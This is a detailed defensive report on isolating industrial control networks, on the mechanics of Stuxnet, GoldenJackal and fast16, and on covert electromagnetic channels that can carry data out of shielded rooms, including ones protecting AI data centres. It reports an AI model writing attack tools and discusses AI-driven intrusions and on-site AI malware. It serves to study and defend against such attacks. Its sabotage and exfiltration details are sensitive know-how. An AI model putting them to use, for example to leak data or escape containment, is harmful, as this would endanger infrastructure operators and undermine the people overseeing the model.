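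The work begins with a list of vital systems, the smallest set that can still deliver the essential service. The owner then identifies the most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for what they need, such as a number of megawatts or gallons a day. This keeps the list short by excluding systems that are important but not needed to deliver the service, such as a power company's billing system. The owner also groups systems by how critical and how exposed they are, so that it can divide the plant internally.

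Next, the owner maps every connection to the vital systems, including links to the office, the internet, cloud services and other utilities, and vendors' routine and emergency remote access. For each connection, the owner records who runs it, what information it carries and how long the plant can manage without that information. FirstEnergy had no such map in 2003, which would have shown the consultant's line.

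Building the separation is the expensive part. The vital systems need their own switches, routers and computers, and must stop relying on services that someone else provides. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists many of these services, including login directories, backups, shared storage and the signals that synchronize computers' clocks. If an owner overlooks one, disconnecting the plant to protect it could cause the outage that the attacker wanted.

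The guide includes an example plan for a fictitious power transmission company, which disconnects in five stages as the threat grows:

1. Staff working from elsewhere lose their access to OT.
2. Staff on the company's own premises lose their remote access to OT as well.
3. The company cuts all connections between OT and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections between its OT and other OT networks.
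5. It isolates its OT and vital systems completely.

The early stages cost little and close the routes that outsiders use most often, while the later ones interrupt automatic data exchange, so staff must do more by hand. The agencies advise owners to decide in advance what will trigger each stage, keep a paper copy of the plan, and test the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may not reveal what it depends on.

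Staff then have to check that the isolation holds. They inspect the routing tables, which set where network equipment sends traffic, for any path between the plant and other networks. They also set up automatic tests that send messages from either side and raise an alarm if one gets across. These checks are especially important where software maintains the barrier, because an intruder who controls the network equipment could quietly reopen a path. Few owners seem ready for them. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, under 10% of OT networks have any monitoring.

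Timing is the main weakness of isolation on demand. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often move in through trusted connections or stolen passwords well before anyone responds to a crisis. Greatwood sells the internal controls he recommends, but his point is sound. Cutting the links stops an attacker from sending new commands over them, but it doesn't stop malicious software that is already inside and has its instructions. The AI models in Booz Allen's test reached the control network so quickly that a real company might still have been deciding whether to begin stage one.

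### What isolation costs

The agencies acknowledge that isolation has several drawbacks. Isolated systems miss security fixes, so old flaws accumulate and become dangerous when the plant reconnects. People outside the plant, including experts who might notice an attack, see less of what is happening. Staff also rely more on USB sticks and other removable media, which can carry malware. Plants usually check these on a separate scanning computer, but it may also stop receiving updates and so fail to recognise new malware. Data diodes can keep some information flowing, though the agencies warn that a badly installed one can disrupt the plant.

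The agencies consider complete physical isolation infeasible for some owners, including organisations whose core service runs over the internet, those with safety requirements that depend on a connection, and those with sites spread over a large area. A power company that owns its fibre-optic cables can reserve particular strands for vital systems, but a rural water utility may have to send its data through a phone company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells owners who rely on a phone company to treat its network as hostile and to encrypt everything that crosses it, using a dedicated device instead of the encryption built into the OT equipment. It calls the result "effective isolation". This arrangement doesn't meet the strict definition of an air gap, and an attacker who disables the phone company's service also cuts the link.

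### The case for disconnecting more

In *The Galactica option*, Sloan (2026) thinks that many things, from home refrigerators to electricity substations, were put online simply because it was possible, and that the benefits no longer justify the exposure now that there are "tireless, capable synthetic hackers". Sloan concedes that someone can still carry a USB stick inside, but guesses that an air gap makes a system about a thousand times more secure, a figure nobody has measured. The refrigerator example proved relevant seven months later, when *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) described waves of cyberattacks on refrigerators across Europe.

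Specialists make this argument more cautiously. Rodda and Mavroudis call restricting public access to OT the most straightforward measure available and a potentially effective one. CISA (2026) describes physical isolation as "the most risk-effective solution" but also offers temporary measures for owners who can't isolate their systems.

Some evidence suggests that owners will secure exposed systems if a regulator asks them to. In October 2024 Censys found nearly 400 operator screens for American water systems on the public internet. Anyone with a web browser could read 264 of them and take full control of another 40. EPA and CISA (2024) describe pro-Russian hackers who used exposed screens at water utilities that year to push pumps and blowers past their normal limits, turn off alarms and lock the operators out. Censys passed its list to the Environmental Protection Agency, which contacted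 the utilities and the software's manufacturer. Within nine days the owners had secured 24% of the open systems, and by mid-November 58%. By May 2025 fewer than 20 of the roughly 300 open systems remained exposed.

Conditions were unusually favourable because all the systems ran the same software, its maker helped customers, and most of the pages named the utility and its location. Some owners added stronger logins instead of disconnecting their systems. Still, the utilities fixed in months a problem that many owners of industrial equipment have left alone for years. Europe's share of the world's exposed systems also fell, from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Censys suggests that new European security rules may have contributed but has not shown that they did.

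Sloan's argument is weakest for substations, because grid operators depend on being connected to them. A substation can leave the public internet and keep a private line to its control centre. This would stop an attacker who only scans for exposed devices, but the substation would not be air-gapped, and an intruder in the control centre could still reach it. Complete disconnection makes more sense for equipment that gains little from its link, such as a pump that a technician already visits every week.

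## Stuxnet and other attacks that crossed an air gap

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, between about 2007 and 2010. The control systems there had no internet connection. People carried Stuxnet in on laptops or USB sticks, most of them probably without knowing it. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

Stuxnet has the most detailed public record of any attack across an air gap. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, from the security company Symantec, explains how the code worked. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, matched the code to photographs and film of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that tracks nuclear programmes, compared it with nuclear inspectors' records. The three agree on most of the mechanics, but the extent of the damage is less certain.

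### A plant used to breakdowns

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins about a thousand times a second to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. At Natanz, Iran ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, with pipes carrying uranium gas from one stage to the next. Its model, the IR-1, came from an obsolete European design and broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran put up with this because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed.

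It also needed a protection system to keep a cascade running when centrifuges broke. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes so that staff could replace it. If the valves cut off too many in one stage, the gas pressure rose, and an exhaust valve let the excess out. Operators were used to seeing a few dead centrifuges on their screens, so a saboteur who broke a few more each month could expect them to blame the machines.

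### Two attacks on the rotors

The oldest analysed version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. It attacked the protection system by infecting the PLCs that controlled the valves, which it at first let work normally. When the plant reached a particular combination of conditions, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The loop went to the operators' screens and alarms, and to the PLC's own program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything. Stuxnet then shut valves at both ends of the cascade, so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that any pressure registered as normal and the exhaust valves stayed shut.

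The faked water level in the Singapore test plant worked on the same principle. But a recording of real readings is harder to spot than a constant value because it contains the usual small fluctuations.

The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. They had Stuxnet stop earlier, and Langner concludes that they wanted to wear out the rotors without giving Iranian engineers an obvious disaster to investigate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that the code closed valves in only six of the 18 cascades in a module, which fits that explanation.

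In 2009 the attackers began targeting the centrifuges' motors. A device called a frequency converter sets the speed of each centrifuge's motor by changing the frequency of the electric current. The IR-1 is designed to run at 1,064 hertz, or about 1,064 turns a second. Stuxnet commanded the converters to go up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then restored normal operation. About 27 days later it commanded them to go down to 2 hertz and back up again, which took 50 minutes. The cycle then repeated.

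The speed of the rotor's wall is

v = 2πrf,

where r is the rotor's radius and f the number of turns per second, so it rises in proportion to the frequency. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, put the wall speed at 334 metres a second at 1,065 hertz. At 1,410 hertz it would be 334 × 1,410/1,065, or about 442 metres a second. The aluminium tube can stand at most 440 to 450. Stress in the wall grows with the square of the speed, so a third more speed means about three-quarters more stress. Slowing down is dangerous for another reason. At certain speeds a rotor vibrates, and it can break each time it passes through one of them.

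Fifteen minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach full speed, and they may have slowed by less than 200 hertz during the half of the attack meant to slow them. Symantec also told Albright and colleagues that it had found no code in Stuxnet to stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges of gas in an emergency. Emptying them might have saved some.

During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the PLC's normal program, so the speed figures in the PLC's memory stopped updating and any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal value. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen number looked right. Staff could have heard the change in sound as 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up again, but people in the cascade hall wore ear protection. Many accounts wrongly say that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings during the speed attack as well. Langner helped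 to spread that idea in a popular talk but later corrected it.

### How Stuxnet recognised its target

Stuxnet spread through ordinary Windows computers, most of which had nothing to do with centrifuges, so the attackers programmed it to check several conditions before sabotaging anything. For the attack on centrifuge speeds, it looked for Siemens engineering software, then for one type of Siemens PLC with a particular communications module. The PLC had to control at least 33 frequency converters made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran.

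After infecting a PLC, Stuxnet delayed its first attack until it had counted 1,111,968 reports from the converters that showed them running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It counted at most 60 reports a minute, so the delay lasted at least 18,533 minutes, or nearly 13 days, and an engineer who tested a newly infected PLC for an afternoon would have seen nothing wrong.

These details point strongly to Natanz. The code for the valve attack was written for six groups of 164 devices, the size of an Iranian cascade, and the speed attack returned the motors to exactly 1,064 hertz. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either make of converter, because Iran had never told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) which converters it used. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the IAEA inspectors who regularly visited the plant.

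### How it got in

The 2007 version spread only through the project files that engineers use to configure Siemens PLCs, and could not spread by itself across a network. Someone had to install it on an engineer's computer or bring in a USB stick with an infected project file for a technician to open.

From 2009 the attackers made Stuxnet spread much more aggressively. New versions copied themselves through local networks and on USB sticks, even to computers without the Siemens software, and used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Langner infers that the attackers could no longer infect authorised staff's computers directly, or that other companies they could not reach looked after the motors.

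Every copy of Stuxnet contained a list of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones. The original infections were at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, between June 2009 and May 2010. The attackers targeted one of the five organisations three times. At another, people put the same infected USB stick into three computers on one day.

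The plant's contractors had legitimate access to its most sensitive systems and, in Langner's judgment, much weaker security than Natanz itself. They carried infected laptops and USB sticks past the guards and plugged them in. The air gap remained in the strict sense, since people carried the data across it, but nobody kept Stuxnet out of that data. Langner thinks industrial security specialists had worried for years about malicious insiders but had overlooked the far larger group of insiders who help an attacker without knowing it.

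Stuxnet left Iran through the same contractors, who also worked for other clients. Langner rules out the popular story that a programming error let it "escape" from an infected PLC to an engineer's laptop, because an infected PLC held only the sabotage code and not the part that spreads. By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

The attackers also used stolen certificates. Windows more readily accepts a driver, a program that runs deep inside the operating system, if a known company has signed it. The company signs with a secret key, and a certificate ties that key to the company's name. In January 2010 someone signed a Stuxnet driver as Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. In July researchers found another driver signed as JMicron, a neighbouring company. Verisign cancelled Realtek's certificate on July 16, almost six months after the signing,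 and JMicron's on July 22.

Windows correctly verified that the signer had Realtek's key, but it could not tell that the signer was not Realtek. Nobody had broken the cryptography behind the signatures. Symantec speculates that a thief may have entered the premises of both companies, which are close together. The theft helped the attackers but was not essential, since the June 2009 version had no signed drivers and still infected computers at four of the five organisations.

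### Discovery and damage

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on June 17, 2010. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 2026 Zero Day article by the journalist Kim Zetter, attributes the discovery to Stuxnet having spread beyond Natanz and made computers crash. The quieter 2007 version had escaped notice even though someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus programs. The purpose of that version became clear only years later.

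Once Iran's telephone company blocked Stuxnet's connections in August 2010, the attackers could no longer update it or see where it was. Even with those connections, they couldn't have called it off. Langner found nothing in the code that would remove the sabotage program from an infected PLC.

The estimate of 1,000 broken centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security. In their first assessment, in December 2010, they concluded from IAEA reports that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. At its peak, Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. Officials close to the IAEA said that as many as a tenth could fail in a normal year, or roughly 220 every three months. A thousand in a few months was well above that rate, though perhaps not far enough above it to make the plant's engineers suspect sabotage.

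Stuxnet is a good explanation for these losses but not the only one. Most of the trouble was in one module, and a batch of badly made centrifuges could have caused it, although that would not easily explain why they took so long to fail. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same months. President Ahmadinejad admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated without reservation that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner is more careful, since nobody outside Iran knows how many PLCs Stuxnet infected. He estimates that it set the nuclear programme back by two years.

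### The Dutch engineer

*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD, had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. The engineer posed as a mechanic for a front company, collected information about the Natanz plant and later helped to deliver Stuxnet there. The story relied on four unnamed intelligence sources. One called the mole "the most important way of getting the virus into Natanz", according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*.

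In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, where Modderkolk works, gave a different account. It named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper had spent two years on the story and interviewed dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch security services, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One source told it that van Sabben had installed a water pump carrying Stuxnet at Natanz.

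Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", as SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports. The 2007 version needed a Windows computer with Siemens software, and a pump doesn't have one. A laptop or project file delivered with the pump could have carried it, but this is a guess. Michael Hayden, CIA director at the time, would not confirm to the newspaper that a pump was used because the matter is still classified. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident, two weeks after the attack according to SecurityWeek and two years after the mission according to DutchNews.

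The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Answering members' questions, interior minister De Jonge told parliament that secrecy law prevented him from replying about "alleged" Dutch involvement (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2024).

Someone probably carried the first version in physically, because the code had no other way to arrive. A Dutch-recruited agent plausibly played some part. Many sources support this, but all of them reached the public through the same small group of journalists. The evidence for the agent's name is weaker, since the 2019 and 2024 accounts disagree even about the agent's nationality, and the evidence for the pump is the weakest. None of this applies to the 2009 and 2010 versions, which Symantec's records suggest arrived through outside organisations and ordinary USB sticks.

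### Spies and other saboteurs

Most other attackers who have crossed an air gap wanted information. In 2008 someone put an infected USB stick into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East, according to *Defending a New Domain* (2010) by William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. The malware, Agent.BTZ, spread through the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones that the military keeps apart from the internet. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. He wrote that the malware was ready to send out secret plans, but did not say that it had sent any. The Pentagon banned USB sticks in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010, presumably because its staff still had to move files.

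*Mind the (air) gap* (2024), by the security company ESET, describes how the spying group GoldenJackal used USB sticks to carry programs onto isolated computers and information back out. The group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, and a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. One of its programs ran on an internet-connected computer and, when someone inserted a USB stick, hid a copy of itself on it. When that person used the stick on an isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder, the copy installed itself and saved a description of the computer to the stick. The next time the stick was in the connected computer, the program sent the description to the attackers, who could then choose new programs for the stick to carry back.

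Staff who carried files back and forth in effect gave GoldenJackal a slow connection to the isolated network. The attackers might wait days for a response, but they could explore the network, change their plans and try again, which Stuxnet's makers could hardly do inside Natanz. GoldenJackal also built two different toolsets for isolated networks in about five years, and each probably cost far less than Stuxnet.

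The most recently disclosed attack is about as old as Stuxnet. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of this sabotage program, parts of which date from 2005. Symantec's *Fast16*, published a few weeks later, showed that the malware interfered with two engineering programs only when they were simulating a nuclear weapon's explosion. The malware lowered the calculated pressure inside the uranium, probably to make a working design look like a failure. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated the calculation on one of them would have got the same wrong answer. David Albright told Zero Day that the evidence points to Iran as the target.

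Zero Day describes the targeted computers as air-gapped, but nobody has published how the fast16 malware reached them. It could have arrived on a USB stick, through a contractor or in a copy of the engineering software.

| Attack | Way in | Data back out | Time to discovery | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2007 version | Infected project file or laptop, brought by a person | None known from Natanz | About three years until anyone found Stuxnet, longer for this version | Opening outside project files only on a separate, checked computer |
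| Stuxnet, 2009–10 versions | USB sticks and contractors' laptops | Names and addresses of infected computers that could reach the internet | About a year | Banning outside sticks and laptops; checking PLC programs from a clean computer |
| fast16 | Unknown | None known | About 14 years until a researcher found it, 21 until publication | Allowing only approved programs and drivers to run |
| Agent.BTZ | USB stick | Possible, but never publicly confirmed | Found in 2008; date of entry not public | Stopping programs from starting automatically from a stick |
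| GoldenJackal | USB stick with a program disguised as a folder | Built to send data back on the same sticks | Up to five years before ESET's report | Allowing only approved programs; never returning a stick to a connected computer |

The last column is a judgment, and each of these controls has gaps. A list of approved programs might not have stopped Stuxnet, which hid inside legitimate Siemens software and carried genuine signatures. Checking the PLC would have revealed the sabotage only from a clean computer, because an infected one hid Stuxnet's changes. Langner considers air gaps, antivirus software and security patches a poor answer to this kind of attack. On the PLC, Stuxnet exploited only features Siemens had included on purpose, not programming errors, and a vendor cannot quickly fix a feature that its customers use.

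A separate speed sensor wired to its own display might have been the most useful protection at Natanz. It would have shown the operators a rotor running at 1,410 hertz while the control system displayed 1,064, although it wouldn't have kept Stuxnet out.

*Jumping the air gap* (ESET, 2021) compared 17 sets of tools for attacking isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. It found no case of a real attacker using sound or electromagnetic leakage, though researchers have often demonstrated both in laboratories. An owner who strictly controls removable media and visiting laptops therefore blocks the route used in nearly every known air-gap crossing.

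But the attacks that came to light may not be typical. Stuxnet became famous after its makers let it spread widely, while the version that stayed in project files sat unrecognised on a public website. The makers of fast16 designed it to stay inside the target's network, and outsiders learned of it only because its name appeared in a leaked American intelligence tool. An equally discreet attack that no leak exposed would be missing from the table. So would every attempt that failed because a guard confiscated a USB stick or a contractor cancelled a visit. Without counts of the undetected attacks and the failed attempts, nobody can say how often an air gap holds.

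### What the attack needed, and what AI changes

Stuxnet took years to build and deploy. Zero Day dates the registration of its internet domains to November 2005 and a test in the United States to early 2006. The attackers installed it at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. Symantec guesses that the later version took five to ten main developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. De Volkskrant reported a total cost of one to two billion dollars, which the security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen have questioned.

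AI has clearly reduced the programming work needed for an attack like Stuxnet. Claude wrote the main attack tool in the Monterrey intrusion, and Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious software flaws, while Stuxnet used four. A small group could probably now write the parts of Stuxnet that spread through Windows, though this is an inference from other attacks and tests, because nobody has published an AI-built equivalent.

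Knowledge of the plant is harder to obtain. Stuxnet's makers knew the numbering of the pressure sensors and the makes of the converters, and Langner argues that they could not have learned enough by studying the computers and network at Natanz. An AI model can read a thousand stolen drawings overnight, but an attacker still has to steal them. AI helps an attacker more against ordinary infrastructure. Langner observes that power plants, substations and chemical works use standard designs from a handful of vendors, so much of what an attacker needs is in manuals that a model can already read.

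AI helps least with testing. Langner is convinced that the attackers built a working cascade and ran it with real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge behaves quite differently. AI cannot supply the gas, though it might help build a simulation good enough to replace some of the trials. That simulation would need measurements from real machines, and any error in it would first appear inside the target. Forescout's researchers ruined a PLC during their AI-assisted test. They lost only the device, but the same mistake at Natanz could have exposed the operation.

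Stuxnet needed a lot of testing because it had to break centrifuges slowly and make the damage look accidental. An attacker who only wants to shut down a water works and doesn't mind being noticed needs less testing, because a clumsy attack is good enough.

The attack also needed a person to carry it. AI does not remove that need, but it may remove the need to recruit anyone. In 2009 and 2010 the attackers only had to infect contractors' computers, which were on ordinary networks, without bribing or persuading the contractors themselves. AI models have since taken over a well-defended office network in AISI's tests. An attacker with such a model could therefore probably infect many of a plant's suppliers at once and wait for one of them to visit. The plant would then depend almost entirely on its inspection of USB sticks and laptops.

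Stuxnet's makers had to program its decisions in advance. Operators at Natanz later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in the cascades, which would have made the valve attack useless, and the code could not adjust. Human attackers can get around this only by sending in a new version or, like GoldenJackal, by waiting for USB sticks to travel back and forth.

An AI model small enough to run on a computer inside the plant could in principle examine an unfamiliar system and decide what to do, with no link to anyone outside. None of the attacks described here used such a model, and using one would be awkward. The model would be a very large file compared with other malware, including Stuxnet, and it would have to run on old control-room computers without slowing them enough for an operator to notice. It would run more easily on a contractor's new laptop left plugged in for a day's maintenance.

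## Faraday cages and the signals that pass through them

Stuxnet could wreck centrifuges without sending back any data, but spyware on an isolated network has to get the stolen information out. GoldenJackal waited for staff to carry it out on USB sticks. A computer also gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, heat and sound, and malicious software can use any of these to send data. The standard defence is a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves very well but does little to stop low-frequency magnetic fields.

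### How metal weakens a field

A radio wave that hits a metal wall sets the electrons in the metal moving, and these give off a wave of their own that sends most of the energy back the way it came. This is reflection. The small part that enters the metal drives currents there, and the metal's resistance turns their energy into heat. This is absorption, and the skin depth measures how quickly it works. The skin depth is the depth at which the field has fallen to about 37% of its strength at the surface:

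δ = √(ρ / (πfμ)),

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency of the field, and μ the metal's magnetic permeability, which describes how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. For copper, ρ is about 1.72 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and μ about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ henries per metre. At 60 hertz, the frequency of the American mains,

δ = √(1.72 × 10⁻⁸ / (3.14 × 60 × 1.26 × 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.0085 metres,

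or 8.5 millimetres. At 1 gigahertz (a billion hertz), close to the frequencies that mobile phones use, the same sum gives about 2 micrometres, some 4,000 times less.

Engineers measure the weakening in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB is a tenfold drop in power, and each skin depth of metal absorbs nearly 9 dB. A copper sheet one millimetre thick absorbs only about 1 dB at 60 hertz. At 1 gigahertz the same sheet is nearly 500 skin depths thick, and nothing detectable comes through the metal itself. Cheap steel also works. A millimetre of mild steel is about 140 skin depths thick at 800 megahertz, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of ways to smuggle data out of an AI data centre. The survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

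Reflection does little against a slow magnetic field either. Metal reflects a field well only if the field has a strong electric part, and close to a wire a slow field is almost purely magnetic. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) calculated that a closed metal box with walls up to 3 millimetres thick weakens magnetic fields below 50 hertz by at most 5 dB, leaving more than half their strength. A compass works inside a Faraday cage for the same reason.

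Special alloys such as mu-metal block magnetic fields better, but a room lined with them needs several layers, weighs several tons and is expensive. Guri and colleagues consider such shielding impractical outside military and scientific sites. Keeping sensors farther away is a cheaper way to weaken the signal. The magnetic field from a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor twice as far away receives an eighth of the field.

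### Doors, pipes and power cables

The metal blocks radio so well that the quality of a real cage depends mostly on its openings. A door must make electrical contact with its frame all the way round, and a worn seal or a propped-open door lets radio through. An inspector can check for leaks by running a transmitter inside the cage and measuring the signal outside.

Air can pass through a metal honeycomb whose holes are too narrow for radio waves. MIRI suggests running air, water and cables through metal ducts with at least two right-angled bends. A metal pipe can carry a signal out as a wire would, so builders must connect it electrically to the cage wall. The water in the pipe also conducts, and MIRI estimates that even fairly pure cooling water could carry hundreds of kilobits a second. One remedy is to let the water fall through air into an open tank, which breaks the conducting path.

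The power cable is harder to deal with because the equipment inside needs electricity. A filter can pass the 60-hertz current and block higher-frequency signals, but one that cut off just above 60 hertz would waste a lot of power. Practical filters therefore pass everything up to at least ten times the mains frequency, and commercial high-security ones typically pass signals of a few kilohertz.

Those high-security filters are part of TEMPEST, the NSA's codename for the field of protection against accidental leakage. In 1985 the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone outside a building could pick up stray radio waves from a computer screen and reconstruct the picture. Such eavesdropping needs no malicious software, because the equipment leaks by itself. NATO's SDIP-27 standard limits this leakage, and together with SDIP-28 it sets zones that keep sensitive computers away from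 other equipment.

NSA 94-106 is an American specification for shielded enclosures. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures designed to meet it weakened signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 dB, to a ten-billionth of their power. A buyer cannot tell from those figures how the enclosure would perform against a magnetic field that changes five times a second.

### Covert channels in the laboratory

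A covert channel sends data through something not meant for communication. The computer scientist Butler Lampson coined the term in 1973, as *SATAn* (2022) recounts. All the experiments described here need a nearby receiver and malicious software already running on the isolated computer. The software doesn't need administrator rights, because it only does ordinary work, such as calculations, at timed moments.

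In ODINI, the software makes the processor alternate between hard work and rest several times a second. The processor draws more current when it works hard, which strengthens the magnetic field around the computer's internal wiring, and a hidden sensor picks up the changes. *MAGNETO* (Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici, 2018) shows that the compass sensor in an ordinary phone can receive the same kind of signal. The compass works in flight mode, so switching off the phone's radios does not stop the attack. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) demonstrates a much faster transmission from a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, to a sensor that costs about three dollars.

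Other channels use electric current or radio. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) sends data along the mains cable to a probe clamped around it. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) uses low-frequency radiation from the computer's power supply, which a phone or laptop can receive with a one-dollar aerial in its headphone socket. The fastest channel described here, *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020), uses the radio signal a computer's memory gives off at around 800 megahertz.

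| Experiment | Signal | Fastest result | Result at longer range | Does it pass a metal cage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODINI | Magnetic, below 50 hertz | 40 bits a second at 5 cm | 1 bit a second at 100 cm, with 10% errors from a desktop computer | Yes, at 100 cm |
| MAGNETO | Magnetic, below 50 hertz | 5 bits a second within 3 cm | 0.2 bits a second at 12.5 cm, with 10% errors | Yes, into a shielded phone bag at 7 cm |
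| Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic, around 1 kilohertz | 133 bits a second at 10 cm | 72 bits a second at 35 cm, with 5.5% errors | Yes, at 72 bits a second |
| PowerHammer | Current in the mains cable, below 24 kilohertz | 1,000 bits a second on the computer's own cable | 10 bits a second at the floor's electrical panel, with 4.2% errors | Along the cable, unless a filter stops it |
| COVID-bit | Radiation, below 60 kilohertz | 1,000 bits a second, with 1–2% errors | Signal still measurable at 2 m | No, according to Guri |
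| BitJabber | Radio, around 800 megahertz | 300,000 bits a second with the aerial close by | 100,000 bits a second through 15 cm of concrete | No |

The highest speeds and the longest ranges come from different tests, so they can't be combined into one result. For example, MIRI credits ODINI with 40 bits a second at 1.5 metres, but ODINI reached that speed only within about 20 centimetres, and even there a fifth or more of the bits were wrong.

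The most worrying evidence about cages comes from Xiao and colleagues, who sent whole messages from a caged computer to a receiver in a nearby drawer, whereas ODINI's test through a cage used a steady tone. With an error-correcting code, which slowed the channel to 41 bits a second, they recovered a 256-byte private key without errors. Sending the key would have taken about 50 seconds.

A thicker wall would weaken their signal more than ODINI's, because theirs changes faster. The skin depth of copper at 1 kilohertz is about 2 millimetres, so a copper wall one centimetre thick would absorb about 40 dB. It would also weigh about 90 kilograms per square metre.

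BitJabber's signal went through concrete but, according to Zhan and colleagues, not through a proper metal shield. An ordinary metal computer case doesn't shield that well, and they could still pick up a usable signal about 3 metres from a computer in one. For COVID-bit, Guri notes that Faraday cages stop electromagnetic radiation, but a millimetre of copper absorbs only about 20 dB at 24 kilohertz, so a thin cage is probably less effective against this channel than against BitJabber.

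PowerHammer gets past most ordinary power filters because manufacturers design them to meet limits on electrical noise. In the United States, those limits start at 150 or 450 kilohertz, far above the frequencies that PowerHammer uses.

These are laboratory results, and ESET found no such channel in the real attacks it compared. Yu, Fu and colleagues find earlier attacks using radio signals from computer memory less convincing because the experiments relied on an ideal electromagnetic environment and stationary equipment. An attacker who can get a sensor to within a metre of a secret computer can often get a USB stick there too, and the stick carries far more data.

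MAGNETO is a partial exception, because the attacker could infect an employee's phone remotely and wait for the owner to put it down near the target computer. This method might suit an AI attacker that can break into many phones at once. The phone would still have to lie within about 12 centimetres of the computer for minutes at a time, and a rule against phones in the room would prevent the attack.

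The channels are also weaker on small devices. With PowerHammer, Guri and colleagues got only 10 bits a second from a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and nearly 5% of the bits were wrong. COVID-bit reached only 20 centimetres from the same device. Many PLCs probably draw power closer to a Raspberry Pi's than to a desktop computer's, so an attacker would do better to send data from an operator's workstation.

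### The limit on a hidden signal

None of these experiments shows how fast a cleverer attacker could go. The Shannon–Hartley formula sets a ceiling for any sender and receiver:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the greatest number of bits a second that the channel can carry reliably, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. ODINI's band was only 50 hertz wide. With the sensor they used, Guri and colleagues worked out a ceiling of between 30 and 300 bits a second, depending on the distance, while the desktop computer managed 1 bit a second at a metre. An owner who fears a very capable attacker should plan for the ceiling, and should remember that a more sensitive sensor would raise it.

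The formula also shows why the gap in power filters matters. MIRI supposes a filter that passes a band 10 kilohertz wide. If the hidden signal is as strong as the noise (S/N = 1), each cable can carry 10,000 × log₂(2) = 10,000 bits a second. A group of eight AI server racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640,000 bits a second.

A defender can use the formula in the other direction, to find out how weak a signal has to be. Suppose the aim is to hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit a second. Then log₂(1 + S/N) must be at most 1,000/1,000,000,000, or 0.000001, and

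S/N ≤ 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 dB below it. The enclosures that weaken radio by 100 dB may not achieve this, because the requirement is relative to the noise, and a hidden transmitter may start out far stronger than the noise.

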